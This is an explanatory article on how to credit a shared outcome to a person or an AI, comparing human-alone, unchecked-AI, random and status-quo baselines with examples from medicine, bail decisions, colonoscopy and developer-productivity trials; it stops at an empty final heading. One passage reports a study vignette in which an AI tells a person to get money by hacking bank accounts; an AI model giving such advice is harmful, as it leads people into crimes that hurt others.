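# Counterfactual baselines for crediting a joint outcome to a human or an AI

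## What it means to credit a shared outcome to a person or an AI

When a doctor treats a patient on the advice of an artificial intelligence (AI) system and the patient recovers, the recovery is a joint outcome, a result that a person and an AI produce together. Credit is the part of that outcome's value that a stated comparison assigns to one of them. The question of credit comes up wherever software recommends and a person decides. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) lists judicial decisions, medical diagnosis and treatment, and online advertising among the uses of such recommendations, and notes that people still make the final decision in many settings, especially where the stakes are high. A hospital that pays for the advice wants to know what it gets for the money, and may also want to know whether the doctor who signs off still makes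 a difference.

Most joint outcomes can't be divided into shares supplied by each party. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a genetics paper first published in 1974, illustrates this with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can fairly measure their contributions by counting bricks. But if one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is absurd, since neither man's work makes a wall without the other's. A doctor and an advising AI resemble the second pair, because the effect of the advice depends on how the doctor takes it, and the doctor's prescription depends on the advice.

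We can still measure how the result changes when one thing is changed, but this always requires a second situation for comparison. Holland (1986) states in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, even if the other cause is only the absence of the first. The question "How much was due to the AI?" doesn't specify that comparison. The AI's advice could be compared with the doctor's own judgment, the hospital's written guideline or a randomly chosen drug. Each comparison gives an answer, and the answers can differ even on whether the doctor or the AI did more.

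A counterfactual is what would have happened had one thing been different, and a baseline is the particular counterfactual that someone compares with the actual outcome. Choosing a baseline does not recover the missing shares. Lewontin criticized splitting the variation in a trait such as height into a part for genes and a part for environment. The split depends on which genes and environments are common in the population, so the same gene can look important in one population and negligible in another. Credit depends on the baseline in the same way, so changing the baseline changes the figure even though the doctor, the AI and the patient stay the same.

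### Potential outcomes and marginal contribution

Statisticians write counterfactuals as potential outcomes. In Holland's notation, *u* is a single case (a patient, say), *t* is the treatment under study, *c* is the alternative and *Y* is whatever measures the result. *Y*ₜ(*u*) is the result that would follow if the case received *t*, and *Y*꜀(*u*) the result that would follow if the same case received *c*. The causal effect of *t* is the difference:

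effect of *t* relative to *c* on *u* = *Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*꜀(*u*)

The baseline *c* and the yardstick *Y* are both part of the definition, so nobody can state an effect without having picked them.

Advice changes a decision, and the decision then changes the result. Ben-Michael and colleagues give each step its own symbol. *D*(1) is the decision a person makes after seeing the AI's recommendation, and *D*(0) is the decision the same person would make in the same case without seeing it. *Y*(*d*) is the result if someone carries out decision *d*. The effect of the advice on one patient is the difference between *Y*(*D*(1)) and *Y*(*D*(0)). *Y*(*A*) is the result of carrying out the AI's recommendation, *A*, with nobody checking it. The notation assumes that the advice can affect the patient only through the decision. This assumption is false if, for example, a doctor persuades a patient to finish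 a course of pills by mentioning that the computer agrees.

*D*(0) is easy to forget, because a hospital's records contain only the decision the doctor made. A count of how often people follow the AI is a poor substitute. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran an experiment in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a bail hearing chooses between cash bail and release without a deposit. A scoring formula recommended one or the other in every case, but the judge saw its output only in a randomly selected subset. The decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where the judge saw it and in 69.9% of cases where the judge did not. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the advice, which raised it by about 5.6 percentage points. This is a net figure, since the advice may have pushed some decisions towards the formula and others away from it.

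Nobody can observe both *D*(1) and *D*(0) for the same case at the same moment, or both of the results that would follow. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and describes two ways around it. One is to assume stability. For example, a person who flicks a light switch believes the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a second ago and nothing else has changed. The other is to estimate an average effect over many cases, *E*(*Y*ₜ) − *E*(*Y*꜀), by exposing some to *t* and others to *c*. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable. But even an accurate average can leave open whether the advice made a difference to a particular patient.

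When the thing one adds or removes is a whole party, the difference is that party's marginal contribution:

marginal contribution of a party = value with the party present − value with the party absent

The value can be a number of recoveries, a sum of money or anything else that *Y* measures. "Absent" also needs a definition, because the doctor's marginal contribution usually depends on what would happen without the doctor. The AI's recommendation might go ahead unreviewed, or the patient might get no treatment.

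The plain counterfactual test has a well-known gap when applied to a single event. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) gives the example of an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made the difference, so under the plain test no voter caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern instead count the fewest other changes, *N*, needed to make a given vote decisive, and define the voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1). In the 11–0 election, five others would have to switch sides first, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, it is 1 for every voter on the winning side.

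Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, find this measure of limited use for people who work with automated systems. It assesses one known set of past actions and assumes that chance plays no part, whereas someone designing a system needs to estimate the human's average contribution over many uncertain future cases. A hospital deciding whether to keep the AI needs that average too, but a family asking about one death needs an assessment of that particular case.

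### Credit, steering and responsibility

Credit in this sense is causal. People often confuse it with two other ideas, but a person or an AI can score high on one of the three and low on another.

Steering means determining which outcome occurs, rather than merely being needed for it. Ferreira Ruiz (2021), in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, explains the difference with an analogy from the philosopher James Woodward. A radio plays nothing unless its switch is on, but the switch has little influence on which station plays, which the tuning dial determines. Suppose a hospital gives no treatment without a doctor's signature, and a doctor approves every AI recommendation unread. Like the switch, this doctor makes a large difference compared with a day when nobody signs, because no patient would be treated that day. But the AI alone determines which drug each patient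 gets, as the dial determines the station.

Ferreira Ruiz also describes a measure of this kind of control that Paul Griffiths and colleagues built from information theory. It is the amount of uncertainty about the effect, in bits, that disappears once someone sets the cause. A signature that is either given or withheld can remove at most one bit of uncertainty about what the patient receives. A free choice among ten equally likely treatments removes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The measure captures how finely a party controls the result but not whether the result is good, so a doctor who prescribed by rolling a ten-sided die would also score 3.3 bits. Writers on AI safety usually mean more than this by steering. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, If Anyone Builds It's supplement to a book on the dangers of advanced AI, describes steering as work towards a destination, which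 has to be known before anyone can judge the steering.

Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility, a person's actual contribution to the outcome, from role duties, legal liability and moral responsibility. An operator may be fully liable in law for a bad result while having contributed very little to it. Even an operator with full authority to overrule the machine may contribute little, for instance because the machine is opaque or because chance leaves the operator's actions little influence on the result.

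An agent may also be causally responsible for an outcome without being to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose drug kills a patient because of a side effect in people with high blood pressure. The doctor's causal responsibility may be complete, but a doctor who had no idea of the side effect is perhaps not to blame. They add that what the doctor should have known may matter more than what the doctor did know. They therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that an agent should expect given the agent's information. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle holds live bullets and no marksman knows which, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. This definition still leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of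 which Chockler and Halpern think a moral verdict needs.

Some formal schemes for human-AI decisions build in such norms. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider an AI that decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to a person. They begin with a counterfactual measure of how much more likely a wrong decision becomes under this arrangement than if a human decided everything. For individual errors, however, they assign responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the mechanism for passing cases on even if the human would also have got the case wrong. Their reason is that an AI that meets their standard should always consider asking for help. That may be a sensible rule for holding designers to account, but it no longer measures what difference the AI made. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility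 Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also starts from how the outcome would change if an agent acted differently, and argues that a fair attribution should take account of what each agent was capable of.

A baseline is still needed even if we ask people who caused an outcome. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants read a story about an AI that tells a person to get money by hacking bank accounts, which the person then does unaided. On average, participants rated the person 83 and the AI 57 for causing the outcome, and 87 and 57 for blame. Their counterfactual judgments about the two did not differ measurably. The crime in the story may have affected the answers, and a null result from about 80 people does not prove that the counterfactual judgments were equal. Still, people seem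 to consider more than counterfactual difference when they judge who caused something.

### An invented case: a doctor, an AI and 100 patients

In an invented example, a doctor sees 100 patients and must choose one of ten treatments for each. Exactly one of the ten works for each patient, and the other nine prevent recovery, even in a patient who would have recovered without treatment. An AI recommends one treatment per patient, and the doctor reads the recommendation before deciding. The patients never learn what the AI recommended, so the advice can affect them only through the doctor's choice. Together, the doctor and the AI produce 85 recoveries.

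The table sorts the patients by what each party would have achieved without the other. "Doctor alone" means the doctor decides without seeing any advice, and "AI unchecked" means someone carries out the recommendation as it stands.

| Who would be right alone | Patients | Recoveries, doctor alone | Recoveries, AI unchecked | Recoveries, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
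| Only the doctor | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Only the AI | 22 | 0 | 22 | 20 |
| Neither | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 80 | 85 |

In the 7 cases where only the doctor would be right, the patients recover because the doctor overrides the AI's recommendation. Of the 22 patients for whom only the AI would be right, 20 recover because the doctor follows the recommendation. The other 2 do not, because the doctor overrides it. The 58 recoveries in the first row are overdetermined, meaning that either the doctor or the AI would have brought them about alone. They raise the same difficulty as the 11–0 election.

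A real hospital could not fill in this table, because it would need to know, for each patient, the results of both the doctor's unaided choice and the AI's recommendation. When the two differ, a patient can receive only one. A randomized trial could estimate the totals in the bottom row, but the rows above are available only because the case is made up.

Four baselines are in common use for a case like this one:

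- The human-alone baseline is the same doctor deciding without the AI's advice, which gives 65 recoveries.
- The unchecked-AI baseline is the AI's recommendation carried out with no human review, which gives 80.
- The random-action baseline is a treatment drawn at random from the ten, each with the same probability, which gives 10 on average.
- The status-quo baseline is what would happen if neither the doctor nor the AI intervened, which gives 70 if the hospital then follows its standard protocol and 20 if the patients then get no treatment.

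In all of these figures, success means that the patient recovered. A hospital that cared mainly about cost, or a patient who cared mainly about avoiding side effects, would count different cases as successes and get different totals from the same 100 prescriptions.

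## Comparing with the person acting without the AI

Under the human-alone baseline, the AI's credit is the difference its advice makes to the result that the same person gets:

AI's credit = value of the joint outcome − value of the person's result without the advice

For the doctor and the 100 patients, the AI's credit is 85 − 65 = 20 recoveries. In this example, the doctor never abandons a correct choice because of the AI's advice. In practice that sometimes happens, so an AI that saved 30 patients but misled the doctor about 10 others would also get a credit of 20.

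Crediting the remaining 65 recoveries to the doctor takes a further step, because 65 is the number of recoveries on a day without the AI. To measure what the doctor added when both were at work, we would have to remove the doctor and see what changed, which this comparison never does. The AI also recommended the right treatment for 58 of those 65 patients. If we credit all 65 to the doctor, the doctor gets all 58 of these overdetermined recoveries only because the comparison removed the AI and kept the doctor.

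### Ways of observing the unaided decision

Showing the advice in a random subset of cases, as in the Dane County bail trial, gives an estimate of the AI's average credit per case. The estimate is imprecise when there are few cases. If the doctor saw the advice for 50 of the 100 patients and not for the rest, a difference of 20 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 37 points. The design also assumes that advice about one patient doesn't change how the doctor treats the next, which is false if the doctor learns from the AI or pays less attention because of it. Randomizing doctors instead of patients avoids this problem, but the trial then needs many doctors because they differ.

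Another design has the same doctor judge the same case twice, some weeks apart, once with the advice and once without. This removes differences between patients from the comparison. It assumes that the doctor has forgotten the case by the second reading and that their skill has not changed. Since a live patient can receive only one treatment, the method suits stored cases with a known answer, such as old scans. A doctor may take less care over those than over live patients.

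The doctor can also write down a decision before seeing the advice and then make a final one. Recording both decisions for every patient shows which choices the advice changed. But the first decision fairly represents unaided work only if the doctor tries as hard as when no advice is coming. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. A careless first decision makes the AI look more useful than it is. Committing to a decision can also make the AI look less useful, if the doctor then defends it against good advice.

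### The doctor before AI and the doctor used to it

None of these designs specifies which version of the person alone should be the baseline. Using an AI for months may change how well a doctor works without it, so the doctor's unaided performance before ever using AI can be a different baseline from their unaided performance after getting used to it.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. After introducing it, the centres used it on some days and not on others, assigned at random. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared adenoma detection rates, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or a cancer. They covered about three months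 before and three months after the AI was introduced, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after its introduction.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma or cancer found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so whether the AI's credit is positive or negative depends on which unaided doctors are the baseline. Compared with doctors accustomed to AI, its credit is 25.3 − 22.4 = 2.9 points. Compared with the same doctors before they had used it, its credit is 25.3 − 28.4 = −3.1 points. Both differences are smaller than the fall in unaided detection and rest on similar numbers of patients, so either could be due to chance.

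The fall may have other causes, because the researchers did not randomize the before-and-after comparison. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres did almost twice as many of these examinations in the second period. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, and unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. On the other hand, the later patients included more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, and the decline persisted after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the reason for the examination. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI.

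A prospective Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among seven inexperienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Among six experienced doctors, it fell from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI, then rose to 27.2% without it. Unaided detection did not differ significantly between the first and last phases in either group.

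The two results are compatible because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI. But their study's phases came in a fixed order, so improvement through practice could have hidden a loss. For the inexperienced doctors, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, long enough to improve through practice alone.

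### How lost skill raises the AI's credit

Write *J* for the joint result, *H*₀ for the person's unaided result before ever using AI, and *H*₁ for the same person's unaided result now. Then:

*J* − *H*₁ = (*J* − *H*₀) + (*H*₀ − *H*₁)

The left side is the credit that a trial measures when it withholds the AI from people who are used to it. The right side is the sum of the change since before the AI arrived and the skill lost since then. The Polish rates give 2.9 = −3.1 + 6.0. If those rates are taken at face value, all of the AI's measured benefit makes up for skill that the doctors had lost.

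The table applies this to the invented doctor, with three possible later years and another 100 similar patients in each.

| | Together | Doctor alone now | AI's credit against the doctor now | AI's credit against the doctor before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 85 | 65 | 20 | 20 |
| Doctor loses skill, joint result holds | 85 | 55 | 30 | 20 |
| Doctor loses skill, joint result falls | 78 | 55 | 23 | 13 |
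| Doctor learns from the AI | 88 | 75 | 13 | 23 |

When the joint result falls to 78, seven fewer patients recover than in the first year, but the AI's credit, measured against how the doctor would now do alone, rises from 20 to 23. Under the same calculation, an AI that teaches the doctor loses credit even though more patients recover.

A meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials put the gain from AI in colonoscopy at 8.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that if the doctors in those trials were using AI in their other examinations, some of that gain may reflect poorer work in the comparison group.

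The right unaided baseline depends on the question. A hospital deciding whether to switch the AI off next week needs to know how its doctors would manage without it now. If the hospital is asking whether it should have adopted the AI at all, it needs to know how they would be doing if they had never used it. Withholding advice at random in a clinic that already uses the AI answers only the first question. Answering the second requires some doctors or clinics to go without AI for the whole period, and doctors who trained with AI from the outset have no earlier unaided record.

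### Developers who would not work without AI

Even the accustomed person can be hard to observe, as METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found with software developers. For its first trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the projects concerned. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers then allowed or forbade AI for each task at random. The yardstick was time:

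effect of AI = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be somewhat harder, so the researchers corrected for this using estimates the developers had made before the random assignment. The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and to experts working on large projects they knew well.

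The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Asking them how long the work would have taken without AI would therefore have given the AI's credit the wrong sign. This matters because surveys are the cheapest way to estimate the baseline. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's staff, who may have had the earlier error in mind, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

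METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers now declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some did not finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned this way.

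With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks missing from the study are likely to be those that gain most from AI. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this suspicion. It estimates a speedup of 6% across all tasks but 12% on those developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

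Selection of this kind can greatly distort the measured credit even when it excludes few patients. Suppose the invented doctor recognizes half of the 22 patients for whom only the AI would be right, and refuses to risk treating those 11 without advice. In a trial on the other 89, there would be 75 recoveries with the AI and 65 without it, a credit of about 11 per 100 patients instead of 20.

METR has considered paying more, running shorter and more intensive experiments, and setting everyone the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot of the last idea, in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that others reached in eight with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so this figure compares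 the two models and does not measure what either model adds to a person working alone.

Comparing completion times also fails if people with AI achieve things that people without it never would, because the unaided person has no completion time to compare. In a note on measures of AI capability, METR warns that many comparisons scaled to human performance stop being useful once a person working with an AI strictly outperforms people alone. Results can still be compared in such cases, for example as 85 recoveries against 65.

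### Other tools and other tasks

A person without the AI still has other help. When AI was forbidden in METR's first trial, developers could not use chatbots or AI code completion, but they could use search engines, some of which run AI in the background, so "without AI" meant that developers did not knowingly use it. The rule also depended on developers following it, and the researchers found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings.

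The AI's credit can depend as much on which tools the doctor may use without it as on the doctor's skill. The figure of 65 recoveries is for a doctor who decides unassisted. If the same doctor would otherwise phone a specialist and reach 77 recoveries, the AI's credit drops from 20 to 8. For a hospital deciding whether to buy the AI, the useful baseline is what its doctors would do without it, which may include using a rival chatbot.

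People without AI may also choose different work. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer with an eight-hour day who writes documents and code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change but not for a document. Without AI, the engineer produces four of each. With AI, the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work and produces four documents and eight code changes. The old workload takes 8 hours without AI and 6 with it, a gain of 33%. The new workload would take 12 hours without AI and takes 8 with it, a gain of 50%.

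The larger figure compares the engineer with someone who does by hand work that only AI made worth doing. The smaller figure ignores the benefit of shifting effort to work that AI has made easier. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two. For instance, if value is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise describes its own estimates of the time AI saves engineers as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would build less or build differently.

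### The case for and against this baseline

The human-alone baseline suits deciding whether to add an AI to work that people already do. If a hospital would have had 65 recoveries without the AI, those recoveries are no reason to pay for it, however often it recommended the right drug. An AI that only repeats what the doctor already thinks gets zero credit, and one that misleads the doctor more often than it helps gets negative credit, even if its recommendations do well when tested separately.

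The objection is that this comparison credits the person with everything they could have done alone, including what the AI did in their place. If an AI takes over a task that the doctor would have done equally well, it gets no credit when credit is measured by patient recoveries. Counting the doctor's time as well would show the time saved, but not who chose the treatment.

Suppose the invented doctor could still treat 65 patients correctly alone, but stops reading their charts and signs whatever the AI recommends, and 80 patients recover. The AI's credit is 80 − 65 = 15, down from 20 when the doctor was checking its work. That is the correct number of additional recoveries compared with the doctor working alone. But it would be a mistake to treat the other 65 recoveries as the doctor's work, because the doctor chose none of the treatments.

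## Comparing with the AI's recommendation carried out unchecked

A doctor who signs every recommendation unread gets no credit under the unchecked-AI baseline, because the patients would get the same treatments if the hospital carried out the recommendations without a signature. This comparison keeps the AI and removes the person's review:

person's credit = value of the joint outcome − value of the AI's recommendations carried out unchecked

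For the invented doctor, who does read the charts, the credit is 85 − 80 = 5 recoveries. The other 80 aren't the AI's work alone, since 58 of them are overdetermined.

When a clinician overrides an AI's recommendation for a live patient, nobody sees what following it would have done. So if the AI never acted alone, researchers can often only put bounds on the results it would have had.

### Rescued and spoiled cases

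An override rescues a case when the doctor's choice succeeds where the recommendation would have failed, and spoils a case when the doctor's choice fails where the recommendation would have succeeded. The doctor's credit is the number of rescued cases minus the spoiled ones, which for the invented doctor is 7 − 2 = 5. Any overrides among the 13 patients for whom neither party would be right replace one wrong treatment with another, so they don't change the total.

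Doctors who work very differently can have the same net figure of 5. A cautious doctor might override five recommendations and be right every time. A bolder one might correct all 20 of the AI's mistakes but spoil 15 good recommendations, changing the outcome for 35 patients. The hospital could gain up to 15 recoveries by teaching the bold doctor when to accept the AI's recommendation, and up to 15 by teaching the cautious doctor to spot more errors. It can't tell from the net figure which training a doctor needs, so it should record rescued and spoiled cases separately.

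### What a reviewer adds by approving

Of the 85 patients who recover, 78 do so after the doctor approves the AI's recommendation. These 78 recoveries add nothing to the doctor's credit, because each patient would have received the same treatment without the review.

This seems unfair to a careful reviewer. Imagine a day on which the AI makes no mistakes. A doctor who studies every chart and a doctor who signs without looking both get zero credit for that day, although the careful doctor would have caught some errors if there had been any. For the patients treated that day, zero is correct, since the review changed nothing for them. As a description of what the review is worth to the hospital it is wrong, and the remedy is to average over the cases that could have arisen:

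expected credit per case = P(AI wrong) × P(doctor corrects it, given that it is wrong) − P(AI right) × P(doctor spoils it, given that it is right)

The invented doctor corrects 7 of the AI's 20 mistakes and spoils 2 of its 80 good recommendations. The expected credit is 0.20 × 0.35 − 0.80 × 0.025 = 0.05 recoveries per patient, even on a day without errors. With ten patients a day, this doctor would rescue nobody on about half the days, so a useful reviewer can easily look idle in a short record. The doctor who never reads the charts has an expected credit of zero every day.

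The average depends on which cases one thinks could have arisen and on how often the AI fails in them. The table keeps the doctor's two rates fixed and changes only the AI.

| AI right, per 100 patients | Rescued | Spoiled | Doctor's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.50 | 1.25 | +16.25 |
| 80 | 7.00 | 2.00 | +5.00 |
| 95 | 1.75 | 2.38 | −0.63 |

With these rates, the review does more harm than good once the AI is right more than about 93% of the time. A real doctor might respond to a better AI by overriding it less, or might find its remaining mistakes harder to spot. The table also counts every recovery equally. If the errors the doctor catches would have killed people and the cases the doctor spoils only delay a recovery, the review could be well worth keeping even when the AI is right 95% of the time.

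### Responsibility as leftover uncertainty

Douer and Meyer apply a similar comparison to the action that the person and the machine end up taking, and leave aside whether that action is a good one. Their measure uses entropy, the uncertainty about which action will occur, in bits. If *p*(*z*) is the probability of action *z*, the entropy is *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*). Some of this uncertainty disappears for anyone who knows what the automation measured, concluded and recommended. The human's causal responsibility is the share that remains:

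responsibility = *H*(*Z* given the automation's part) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

A person who always complies scores 0, and a person whose actions are statistically independent of the automation scores 1. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, interpret a score of 0 to mean that the same outcomes would have followed without human involvement, which is the unchecked-AI baseline. As with approvals, the human gets no credit for agreeing with the machine. If both classified every case perfectly, the human would score 0 even if they never looked at the machine's output.

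Douer and Meyer demonstrated the measure on a schematic weapon system. An automated module classifies each object it detects as a target or a non-target. A human operator, who has separate information about the object, sees the module's classification and decides whether to fire. The module and the operator each have a detection sensitivity, which describes how well they can tell targets from other objects. It is the distance between the average readings for the two kinds of object, measured in standard deviations. The calculation assumes the operator knows how reliable the module is and combines both sources of information optimally.

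The operator's responsibility score is often low, even though the operator has the final say in every case. It falls below 20% when the module's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and is close to 0 when it is more than three times as high. With equal sensitivities, the operator scores 40–60% if both are accurate and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor module adds little to the operator's own judgment. The score also rises when the operator and the module's designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. With a module three times as sensitive as the operator, a large disagreement raises the score from under 10% to 40–50%, because a rational operator then has reason to distrust even an accurate verdict. The score is the same whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator stops it, although that difference matters under a status-quo baseline.

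Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human has much influence. The calculation supports this, but a low score does not show that the human is dispensable. Suppose a module labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator vetoes one in every thousand of those labels and otherwise follows the module. The operator's responsibility is about 0.6%, whether the vetoes save buses full of civilians or let enemy tanks escape, because entropy depends only on how often the operator departs from the module. If the vetoes save the buses, the operator's credit in lives saved could be large.

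The measure also assumes that the abilities of the human and the machine stay constant. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, modelled decisions in which these abilities change. They found that the person's responsibility is sensitive to changes in their detection ability, for instance through fatigue, and call the result a "Responsibility Cliff". An average over a whole shift could hide such a drop in responsibility.

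### Laboratory tests of the responsibility model

Real people may not combine information as well as the ideal operator does. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students acting as factory inspectors. On each trial, a participant saw a rectangle representing an item and judged whether the item was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be longer. A red or green signal showed an automated system's classification. The researchers varied the difficulty between participants by changing how much the lengths of intact and defective items overlapped. Each participant worked with two systems, one that classified 87% of items correctly and one that classified 69% correctly.

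The table gives the average results. The fourth column is the sensitivity of the person and system together minus that of the system alone. This difference is the person's credit, measured by sensitivity, under the unchecked-AI baseline.

| Participants' sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Sensitivity together | Gain over system alone | Responsibility, predicted | Responsibility, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
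| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | +0.1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | +1.1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | +0.3 | 47% | 60% |

Three of the four predictions were within 13 percentage points of the measured responsibility score. The exception was the group with poor sensitivity and the accurate system, who scored 46% instead of the predicted 12%. They overestimated their own ability and overrode the system too often. Their score was higher than predicted because they were making the result worse, and they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the signal.

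A further experiment with 30 students, all with poor sensitivity, gave almost the same result for the accurate system, 43%. It also included an equally sensitive system with a threshold set so low that it flagged 99.6% of defective items and 65% of intact ones. The model predicted that participants' responsibility would rise to 73% with this system, and it rose to 85%. Participants gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Copying the system would earn about 22 points per 100 trials, while ideal use of the rectangles alone would earn about 26. A person with much poorer sensitivity than the system could therefore still add value by departing from its recommendations, because its threshold did not suit the scoring.

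Across the six conditions in the two experiments, predicted and measured responsibility had a correlation of 0.98, so the model ranks situations well. But in two of those conditions the measured score exceeded the prediction by more than 30 points, so the high correlation doesn't mean the predicted levels are right.

### A control room with zero responsibility

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. A sensor in each of its 30 milk containers alerts the control room when the container is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a short circuit in one of the sensors produces a false alert. If the operator complies, the detergent ruins the remaining milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. An operator who suspects a false alert can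 climb the container and look, but if the alert was true, the 15-minute delay costs 750 shekels.

99.975% of alerts are correct. The operators estimated that their memory of whether a container was empty would be right nine times out of ten. Even if an operator believes after an alert that there is still milk inside, the container is empty in 99.775% of cases. The expected loss is about 11 shekels from pressing the button and about 748 from going to look, so the best policy is always to press the button. The alert fully determines what an operator following this policy does, so the operator's calculated responsibility is 0.

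The researchers then described three incidents to an operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the chief financial officer. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined a full container, losing 10,000 shekels. The operator among the five assigned the one in the story little responsibility, while the other four assigned full or nearly full responsibility. In the second, the loss was 2,000 shekels and the alert came at a more plausible time, and the supervisor and both managers assigned only partial responsibility. In the third, an operator caused a delay by checking an alert that turned out to be true. Most of the five thought checking was right, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the loss.

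Douer and colleagues describe these answers as anecdotal, and five people are too few to show how managers in general judge operators. The managers may also have been right. Climbing the container is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%. In the first incident, the shift manager had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full one lasts about four hours, so anyone who knew this had good reason to doubt the alert. The supervisor and both managers said that the operator should have consulted the shift manager. The model leaves out that option, and its value of zero applies to an operator who relies on memory and can only flush or climb. A manager might also hold the operator responsible because supervising the containers is the operator's job, regardless of the operator's causal contribution.

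### Human contribution to AI-assisted text

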